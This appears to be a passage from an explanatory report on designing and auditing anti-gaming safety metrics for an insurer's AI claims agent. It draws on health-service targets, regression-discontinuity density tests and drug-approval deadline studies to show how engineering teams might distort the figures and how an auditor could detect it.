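When an indicator is based on a sample of claims, a team can't improve it by discouraging complaints or by cleaning up only what outsiders search for. A team could still keep troublesome claims out of the sample by marking them "under review", draw a second sample if it disliked the first, or choose lenient reviewers. The insurer can make this harder by having someone outside the claims team draw the sample from the payment records.

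### Freezing definitions

Even an honestly drawn sample can mislead if the way it is labeled changes. In late 2025, the reported prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to changes in the training and procedures of the reviewers who label the sample. Readers can't tell how much of the increase, if any, was real. Meta plans to use AI in future measurements, which could shift the figure again. Google's *Transparency Report* likewise notes that YouTube keeps improving its measurement method.

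The insurer could keep its definitions unchanged for a year at a time. When it changes one, it could apply both the old and new versions to the same material for two or three quarters and show both results. Pinterest makes this kind of comparison when it replaces the model that helps choose its sample, checking that the two estimates agree within their margins of error.

In principle, the insurer could correct for a new judge's mistakes instead:

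true rate = (reported rate − share of safe replies flagged) ÷ (share of breaches caught − share of safe replies flagged).

If the judge catches 80% of breaches, wrongly flags 1% of safe replies and reports a breach rate of 2.6%, the true rate is (2.6 − 1) ÷ (80 − 1), or 2.0%. If it wrongly flags 1.5% of safe replies instead, the true rate is 1.4%. At such low rates, it is safer to run both judges on the same 500 replies and have a person read the ones they disagree on.

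Parallel runs take little extra work when software does the judging, but much more when people must complete two versions of an assessment. A frozen definition also goes out of date, and a team may defend an outdated definition because it excludes a new kind of attack. The insurer could report results for new attacks on a separate line until the next annual revision.

### Pairing speed with recurrence

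YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* explains why the company doesn't rely only on how fast it removes videos. A rule-breaking video that stays up for more than a day but gets only 100 views may do less harm than one that reaches thousands of people within hours. Meta similarly reports prevalence alongside precision, the share of its enforcement decisions that were correct. If it reported only prevalence, it could lower that figure by deleting anything doubtful.

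For the insurer, the natural partner to closing time is recurrence:

recurrence = repairs that fail a later retest ÷ repairs retested.

A narrow fix improves closing time but worsens recurrence when a tester tries a reworded attack a month later.

This pair doesn't stop engineers from splitting findings or choosing easy ones, because trivial problems close quickly and seldom return. The insurer should therefore calculate both figures only for serious findings, using the severity the tester assigned in the first two days. Manheim expects gaming to be harder when several measures pull in different directions, but warns that designers will also find it harder to predict how people will respond. Soviet planners had this problem with each requirement they added. No study described here tests whether paired indicators resist gaming better than single ones.

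### Ranges instead of pass marks

Inspectors spotted the altered ambulance times by plotting all of them. The insurer could similarly show how many serious findings took less than a week, one to four weeks, one to three months, or longer. An engineer would then gain little by moving one finding from day 31 to day 29.

The median should include open findings. In the earlier example, the team cut its median from 12 days to 8 by leaving the four slowest of nine findings open. If the insurer counts all nine, the median is 12 days once those four have each been open longer than that.

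Test results should also be reported as a range. Meta's *precision metric* page gives the example of reporting that 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 decisions were correct. A range discourages managers from celebrating a change that could be due to chance, but it can also give them an excuse to ignore a gradual rise. If attack success rises from 2% to 2.5% and then 3%, each step is within the margin of error for 500 prompts, so executives should look at several quarters together.

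Companies can rarely do without pass marks, because someone has to decide whether a release can launch. Manheim describes how airlines treated a legal limit on crews' working hours as a target, scheduling crews as close to it as they could. Similarly, if the insurer tolerates $10,000 of expected fraud a quarter, the claims team may keep raising the agent's payment limit until expected fraud reaches that amount.

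### Counting problems found and problems left

A team that searches harder will find more problems, so a dashboard that shows only open findings can make that team look worse. Suppose one team finds 12 serious problems and fixes 10, while another finds 30 and fixes 24. The second team has six open findings and the first has two, although the second has fixed more than twice as many problems.

Bevan and Hood mention St George's, a London hospital trust that twice drew attention to failures in its own heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the work. They fear that under strong targets, such organisations will learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and start gaming the figures as others do.

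The insurer could show problems found, repaired, closed without repair and still open as four separate numbers. It would set no target or colour for the number found. Showing closures without repair separately stops a team from counting accepted risks as repairs. This adds almost no work if the tracking software already records why each problem was closed.

A team could still keep all four numbers low by not looking for problems. An outside tester could check for this by searching independently and comparing results with the team's. If the tester finds ten serious problems and the team had already recorded six of them, the team has probably found about 60% of the problems that such a tester can find. The estimate is rough with so few cases, and it will be too high if both miss the same obscure attacks.

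### What happens when no bonus depends on the number

Many of these designs work best with weak rewards, but the Wisconsin hospitals with private reports showed that people may ignore a measurement without consequences. Those consequences can be something other than a bonus. At Pinterest, when the prevalence measured for a policy changes by more than that policy's threshold in a week, the system alerts an employee responsible for responding. Bevan and Hood quote an older description of most indicators as "tin openers rather than dials", meaning that they should start an investigation but can't settle it.

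The insurer could decide in advance that a bad attack result lowers the agent's payment limit until the engineers fix the problem. The executives would be acting on the risk without judging anyone's performance. The product team would still want a good result, because a lower limit means more work for claims staff, so somebody else should choose the prompts. Somebody else would still need to choose them even if there were a bonus for accurate forecasts, as in Weitzman's scheme.

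### Ranking the designs

The table ranks the designs by the strength of the evidence that they resist manipulation or expose it. The first five count as tested because someone has tried them, at least in simulation, and measured the results. The others are plausible but rest on theory, company practice or argument. The order within each group is a matter of judgement.

| Rank | Design | What it blocks | Main cost | Evidence | Gaming that remains |
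|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested: 1 | Unannounced repeat measurements | False readings | Inspectors' time | Randomised trial in Gujarat, as part of a package | Choosing the wrong thing to measure |
| Tested: 2 | Fresh tests after a freeze | Tuning a system to known prompts | Writing new prompts | Scores fell on altered tasks in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* | Leaks through the vendor; models that recognise tests |
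| Tested: 3 | Limited feedback from a reused test | Repeated attempts until one passes | Less information for engineers; large samples | Proof and simulation by Dwork and colleagues | Prompts that don't represent real attacks |
| Tested: 4 | Random samples of live use | Suppressing reports | Reviewers' time | Sampling theory, simulation and daily use at Pinterest | Lenient labels; cases kept out of the sample |
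| Tested: 5 | Full distributions and ranges | Crowding at a threshold | Harder to read | Exposed altered ambulance times | Starting the clock late |
| Plausible: 6 | Random draw from a published pool | Neglect of unmeasured topics | Stress and higher pay | Economic model by Ederer and colleagues | Neglect of topics outside the pool |
| Plausible: 7 | Frozen definitions with parallel runs | Improvement by redefinition | Double measurement | Practice at Pinterest; the Instagram case | Defending outdated definitions |
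| Plausible: 8 | Paired indicators | Fast but poor repairs | Retesting | Reasoning and company practice | Choosing easy problems |
| Plausible: 9 | Separate counts of found and unresolved problems | Avoiding discovery, hiding accepted risks | Very little | Reasoning only | Not looking |

A design can be worth adopting even if it ranks low. Separate counts have the weakest evidence, but they are so cheap that the insurer has little reason to wait for a study before adopting them.

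### The insurer's dashboard, rebuilt

The insurer licenses the model behind its claims agent and can't examine how the model works, but it can observe the agent's inputs and outputs and what gets paid. The table replaces the four original lines with measurements that use only this information. The results and hours are invented.

| Old line | New line | Sample | Result | Staff hours per quarter |
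|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems assessed: 96% | Assessments that hold up when someone repeats part of them | Both customer-facing systems, plus 10 of the other 46 assessed systems at random; two topics drawn from the pool of eight | Both customer-facing systems hold up; 8 of the 10 others do | 48 |
| Attack success: 2% | Success of fresh prompts on a frozen release, by system, with the agent's payment limit | 300 documents for the agent, 200 messages for the assistant | Agent 8% (range 5–12%), limit $500; assistant 0.5% (range 0.1–2.8%) | 55 |
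| Median time to close a finding: 12 days | Serious findings found, repaired, closed without repair and still open, with failed retests | All serious findings; three reworded attacks on each of last quarter's 15 repairs | 20 found, 15 repaired, 3 accepted as risks, 14 open; 4 of last quarter's 15 repairs failed | 15 |
| Incidents: 3 | Estimated wrong payments, beside reported incidents | 200 of the 1,000 riskiest claims, 200 of the other 9,000 | About 40 wrong payments; 3 reported incidents | 67 |

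The estimate is based on four hours for each repeated assessment, six minutes to write each prompt, five hours to check the judge, an hour to retest each repair and ten minutes to review each claim. The total is 185 hours a quarter, or about 40% of one full-time employee's time. A company that can't spare this much time could halve the samples and accept wider ranges.

The assessment line is still imprecise. If 8 of 10 randomly chosen assessments hold up, anywhere from 23 to 44 of all 46 could hold up. This range is much less reassuring than 96%, but it describes the quality of the assessments rather than the number of completed forms.

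The payment line also needs a warning about uncertainty. In this invented quarter, reviewers found eight wrong payments among the riskiest claims and none in a sample of 200 from the other 9,000, which gives the estimate of 40. But the error rate among those 9,000 claims could still be as high as about 1.9%, or some 170 wrong payments. If the executives can't accept that uncertainty, reviewers should spend their next hours checking more of those claims.

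The vendor could also change the model without warning. The insurer can ask for notice in the contract, and it can send the same 50 harmless prompts every day to look for a sudden change in the answers. It wouldn't score the answers, but if they changed suddenly, the testers would repeat the attack test early and recheck old repairs.

Reporting the two systems separately makes the biggest difference. The old 2% figure combined a vulnerable agent with a fairly safe assistant, and most of the prompts went to the assistant. With 1,000 attempts a quarter, an 8% success rate and a $500 payment limit, the agent's expected quarterly loss is $40,000, four times what the insurer decided to tolerate. Until the engineers reduce the agent's success rate, the executives would have to lower its payment limit to $125.

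## Checking whether a dashboard has been distorted

People can still game the rebuilt dashboard, since a reviewer can label claims leniently and an engineer can start timing a fix late. Executives therefore need someone who doesn't produce the figures to audit them now and then. The auditor might start with a figure that looks good, such as "90% of findings closed within 30 days".

Bevan and Hood describe four situations in which a target can be reported as met, and point out that nobody can tell from the reported figure alone which one applies.

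| State | What it would mean at the insurer | Where the auditor would see it |
|---|---|---|
| All is well | Engineers fix findings properly within 30 days, and other safety work continues | Every check comes out clean |
| The team met the target by neglecting unmeasured work | The fixes are real, but nobody looks for new attacks | Work logs |
| The team met the target in a way that defeats its purpose | Engineers block the exact wording of each attack and nothing else | Retests and outside sources |
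| The team missed the target, and altered data hide this | Staff backdate closures or reclassify late findings | Records, counts, dates and definitions |

The third state is easy to mistake for success. In 2005 a voter raised with Tony Blair, then prime minister, the target for family doctors in England to see patients within 48 hours. In many areas, patients could no longer book further ahead than that, which improved the figures but didn't help a patient who wanted to come in the following week.

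### Seven checks, in order

The order of the checks matters because a pattern in the closing dates means little until someone has checked that the dates are real. The methods come mostly from health-service audits and economics, so it is an inference that they would work together on an AI safety team.

| Check | Honest record | Distorted record | Innocent cause of the same pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
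| 1. Trace a figure to its records | Tickets and release logs agree, and mistakes go both ways | Files are missing, and mistakes mostly shorten closing times | Software starts the clock when a manager accepts the ticket |
| 2. Reconcile opening and closing counts | Every finding that left the list has a reason and a date | Old findings vanish just before the quarter ends | A scheduled clean-up of duplicates |
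| 3. Look for bunching at thresholds | Closures thin out smoothly past day 30 | A pile just before the deadline and a gap just after it | Engineers hurried, or releases follow a weekly cycle |
| 4. List changes of definition | Some changes make the figures worse | Changes follow bad results and always help | Testers adopted a more accurate method |
| 5. Retest a random sample of closed findings | Few problems recur | Many recur, especially after last-minute closures | The vendor replaced the model after the fix |
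| 6. Compare with an independent source | Both sources move the same way | Only the dashboard improves | The sources cover different periods or events |
| 7. Compare the work log with the team's ranking of risks | Hours roughly follow the ranking | Hours move from top-ranked risks to reported lines | The team had neglected the reported problems |

### Tracing figures and reconciling counts

The auditor picks some closed findings at random and traces each from the dashboard to the ticket, the tester's original log and the software release that contained the fix. In 2014 the National Audit Office checked waiting times at seven hospital trusts in a similar way. According to The Independent's *Doubts over NHS waiting time figures, after watchdog uncovers 'inconsistencies'*, 202 of 650 patient files were incomplete, and the auditors found 167 errors in recording when a wait began or ended. They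 couldn't tell whether the errors were deliberate, but the BBC's *NHS waiting time data for elective surgery 'unreliable'* reports that overall the practices concealed delays rather than exaggerating them.

The direction of the errors is a useful clue, because careless mistakes should lengthen about as many recorded times as they shorten. If the auditor finds 12 wrong dates at the insurer and 11 of them shorten the closing time, a split this uneven would happen by chance in about one in 160 such audits. The pattern doesn't prove intent, since software that starts the clock late would also shorten the recorded times. The auditor can check whether such errors are equally common among findings closed on day 5, when nobody had a reason to shorten the recorded time.

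The stock-and-flow equation then shows how many findings left the list without explanation. But the totals can balance by accident, for example if someone deletes three old findings in the same quarter that three others reopen after failed repairs, so the auditor should also match individual ticket numbers. Each quarter's opening count should equal the previous quarter's closing count. If it doesn't, someone has revised past data between reports.

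The same idea works for tests. If the vendor billed the insurer for 620 test conversations and the safety team reported on 500, the auditor can ask about the other 120. Those runs may have crashed, or someone may have left them out because they didn't like the results.

### Bunching at a 30-day deadline

The spike in ambulance times at eight minutes was obvious on a chart. Economists test for such spikes formally with a density test, which compares how densely results are packed on either side of a cutoff. *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (McCrary, 2007) illustrates the test with a doctor who plans to give a heart drug to the patients in waiting room A and a placebo to those in room B. If patients in room B learn of the plan and move, room A becomes crowded.

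The test first counts results in narrow bands, none of which straddles the cutoff. It then fits a smooth curve to the counts on each side separately and compares the heights of the two curves where they meet the cutoff:

jump = ln(height just before the cutoff) − ln(height just after it).

A jump of zero means the curves meet, and a jump of 0.69 means results are twice as dense just before the cutoff as just after it. When McCrary applied the test to elections to the US House of Representatives, he found no significant jump in the Democratic candidate's margin at the point between losing and winning, as one would expect when thousands of voters can't coordinate. He did find a strong jump in votes on bills inside the House, where members can trade favours. The test can miss manipulation that moves results in both directions, but a deadline gives people a reason to move them in only one direction.

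Suppose the insurer applied its 30-day deadline to all findings for a year, and the team closed 200 of them. The auditor counts how many the team closed in the three days before each finding's deadline and how many in the three days after.

| Period | Closed on days 28–30 | Closed on days 31–33 | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the deadline existed | 11 | 9 | 82% |
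| First year of the deadline | 24 | 6 | 0.14% |
| Last quarter of that year alone | 6 | 2 | 29% |

The last column assumes each closure is equally likely to fall on either side of the deadline. The insurer records closing times in whole days, and *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) notes that this test works for such data and gives exact probabilities even with few cases. Closures do become less frequent with time, so slightly more would fall on the earlier side even without distortion. But if 55% normally fell there, as in the year before, 24 or more out of 30 would still happen by chance only 0.4% of the time. If closures would otherwise have split about evenly, roughly nine findings moved from one side of the deadline to the other.

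### What a pile before the deadline means

Those nine findings may have moved because engineers worked faster. English A&E visits were 2.5 times as likely to end in the ten minutes before the four-hour limit as in any other ten minutes, according to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* (2018), but the target also shortened waits and reduced deaths. The auditor therefore has to compare the 24 tickets with the release log. If the fixes were running by day 30, the team met the deadline, but if some went live on day 35, someone closed those tickets early.

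A weekly schedule can also produce a spike in closures. If testers record findings at a Monday meeting and engineers release fixes on Wednesdays, closures will cluster on days 2, 9, 16, 23, 30 and 37. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) recommends checking false cutoffs, where nothing should change, when estimating the effect of a real one. For closing dates, this means repeating the count around days 16 and 23. The book also suggests repeating the count with wider ranges. Seven days on each side is a good choice here because it includes every weekday.

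Another clue is whether the pile moves when the deadline changes. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied 1,034 drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a 12-month deadline for ordinary drugs, approvals piled up in month 12. After 1997, when the deadline became ten months, they jumped in month 10. Approvals hadn't piled up in either month before the agency had deadlines. If a weekly release cycle caused the insurer's pile, changing the deadline from 30 days to 21 wouldn't move it like that.

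### Why density tests need many cases

With only one quarter's data, the auditor would have seen six closures before the deadline and two after it, a difference that could easily be chance. The full density test needs far more data. By McCrary's formula for the margin of error, a doubling at the cutoff would be barely statistically significant with about 115 findings on the crowded side and 58 on the other, all close enough to the deadline to affect the curves. The insurer closed 200 findings that year, most of them far from day 30. McCrary's simulations used between 1,000 and 50,000 cases.

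A manipulation test can find nothing because it has too little data, but people often take that result as evidence that there was no manipulation. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*, reran 45 of these tests with data from 36 publications. In more than 44% of them, the data couldn't rule out a 50% jump at the cutoff. An auditor with few cases should report "too few to judge" instead of "no sign of manipulation".

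Some manipulation leaves no pile of results just below the threshold. Researchers have studied this problem in p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until a result looks statistically significant. *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (2022) found that tests more easily detect researchers who stop as soon as they pass the threshold than those who try everything and report the best result. A safety team that runs an attack test ten times and reports the lowest rate may likewise land well below the threshold. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) shows mathematically that mild selective reporting can escape any test based on the distribution of results. A better formula won't solve this, but the vendor's bill might reveal the extra test runs.

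### Changes of definition

The auditor lists every change made in the past two years to a definition, prompt set, judge or register, along with its date, who proposed it and how it affected the figure. Old board reports help because the current documentation may describe only the current rules. If the raw data still exist, the auditor recalculates recent results under the old definition.

Honest changes to a metric should sometimes make it look worse. If each change were equally likely to improve or worsen the figures, the chance of six changes all improving them would be 1 in 64. There could still be a good explanation, such as one project that fixed six known sources of false alarms. Timing helps to distinguish legitimate changes from distortion, since a change that staff planned months ahead is less suspicious than one proposed the week after a line turned red.

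### Retesting closed findings

Records can be perfect even if the repairs don't work. To check the repairs, the auditor draws 40 of the year's 200 closed findings at random, including any that the team would rather leave out, and has a tester repeat the original attack and a few reworded versions. Suppose 10 of the 40 problems recur:

recurrence = 10 ÷ 40 = 25%, with a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 40%.

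Across all 200 closures, this rate means that about 50 fixes didn't hold, or somewhere between 28 and 80. The dashboard shows 200 closed findings, but only about 150 are lasting repairs, and possibly as few as 120. The interval is wide, but even 28 failed fixes would be enough to act on. At an hour each, the 40 retests take about one working week. If none of the 40 findings recurred, the true recurrence rate could still be as high as about 9%.

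The auditor should next separate the ten failures by type. Suppose the original attack still works in four cases, and only a reworded version works in the other six. The six look like narrow fixes, which is Bevan and Hood's third state. In the other four, either nobody fixed the problem or the fix was later undone. If the vendor still offers the model version that was running when the ticket closed, the tester can try the attack on it. If the attack fails on the old version but succeeds on the new one, the cause is probably the vendor's update rather than a mistake by the engineers. Findings that managers closed as accepted risks will recur, so the auditor should exclude them before drawing the sample.

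Last-minute closures are worth retesting separately. Among 337 drugs from the years with deadlines, Carpenter and colleagues found that those approved in the last two months before the deadline had about seven times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and about three times the odds of a serious new warning on the label. The approval dates were genuine, so the likely problem was haste. The study is observational, and a related earlier article led to a debate with FDA officials, but the pattern also appears without formal deadlines. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals worldwide surge in December, at month-ends and before national holidays, and that these drugs also cause more harm. The retest is therefore worthwhile even when a cluster of closures has an innocent explanation.

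At the insurer, the auditor could retest all 24 findings closed on days 28 to 30. If 12 recurred, the recurrence rate would be 50%, twice the rate in the random sample. The auditor should keep the two results separate, because adding the suspicious cases to the random sample would exaggerate the overall rate.

### Comparing with an independent source

An independent source is one that the team can't easily influence, such as the patient surveys used to check A&E waits. For the claims agent, the insurer could use fraud losses from the finance department's payment records. Suppose the reported attack success rate halves over a year while confirmed fraud per 10,000 claims rises by a third. The test may have stopped representing real attacks, or there may be more fraudsters. Finance may also confirm a fraud months after the payment, so this quarter's losses could reflect last year's software.

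The auditor should compare how the sources change over time as well as their levels. Two sources that define fraud differently can disagree by the same amount every year without any distortion. A gap that opens soon after executives set a target is harder to explain by different definitions.

### Where the hours went

All the checks so far could come out clean at a team that has simply stopped looking for new attacks. To detect this kind of effort diversion, the auditor needs to know how the team spent its time before and after the dashboard began:

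reported share = evaluation hours spent on dashboard lines ÷ all evaluation hours.

In this invented example, the team spends 600 hours a quarter on evaluations. Before showing the engineers these hours, the auditor also asks them to rank the risks they worry about most.

| Evaluation work | On the dashboard? | Engineers' ranking | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of attack on the claims agent | No | 1 | 180 | 60 |
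| Forged photographs | No | 2 | 120 | 30 |
| Excessive permissions | No | 3 | 60 | 30 |
| Standard attack prompts | Yes | 4 | 150 | 330 |
| Tests for risk assessments | Yes | 5 | 90 | 150 |

The share of the team's hours spent on work the dashboard reports has doubled from 40% to 80%, while the share spent on the engineers' two biggest worries has fallen from 50% to 15%. The rise in the reported share doesn't by itself show that hours were diverted, because the share can also rise when a team grows. If the team had kept its 360 hours of unreported work and added 300 hours for the dashboard, the reported share would have risen to 60% without taking any hours from other work.

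The shift in the table could still be a gain if the team had neglected the standard prompts before, and a new dashboard may need extra work in its first quarter. The ranking helps the auditor judge the shift, but engineers tend to give high ranks to work they enjoy, and some may have come to see the dashboard's lines as the real risks. A ranking made before the dashboard began avoids the second problem. The auditor can also ask what the team found in the 120 hours it used to spend on new attacks. If that work turned up two serious flaws a quarter, the company has probably lost something valuable.

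Few teams keep careful timesheets, and staff may log general work under a dashboard metric because its timesheet code is convenient. Test logs and calendars can provide a rough check on the timesheets. The company shouldn't set a target for the share of hours logged to dashboard metrics, since engineers could meet it by relabelling their hours.

### The auditor's verdict

Each line of the dashboard should get its own verdict, because a team can report incidents honestly and still close findings carelessly. A line can be in more than one of Bevan and Hood's states. At the insurer, the six narrow fixes put the line for closed findings in the third state, and the lost exploration puts it in the second. The cluster of closures before day 30 puts it in the fourth as well only if the release log shows that fixes went live after their tickets closed.

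Each state calls for a different response. If the team has neglected unmeasured work, executives can protect hours for it or put less weight on the target. If the team's fixes are narrow, executives need to change what counts as a repair. Only altered data justify investigating the people involved, and the auditor should then note who raised the problem, so that a team isn't put at a disadvantage for being honest. Of the nine NHS trusts that had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, four had identified the adjustments themselves, and the other five cases were discovered only after pressure from outsiders.

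The hardest verdict to support is that the dashboard has not been distorted, because the auditor may have found no problems only because there was too little data. The auditor should therefore state how large a problem each check could have missed. For example, if a retest of 40 findings shows no recurrences, the true recurrence rate could still be as high as 9%.
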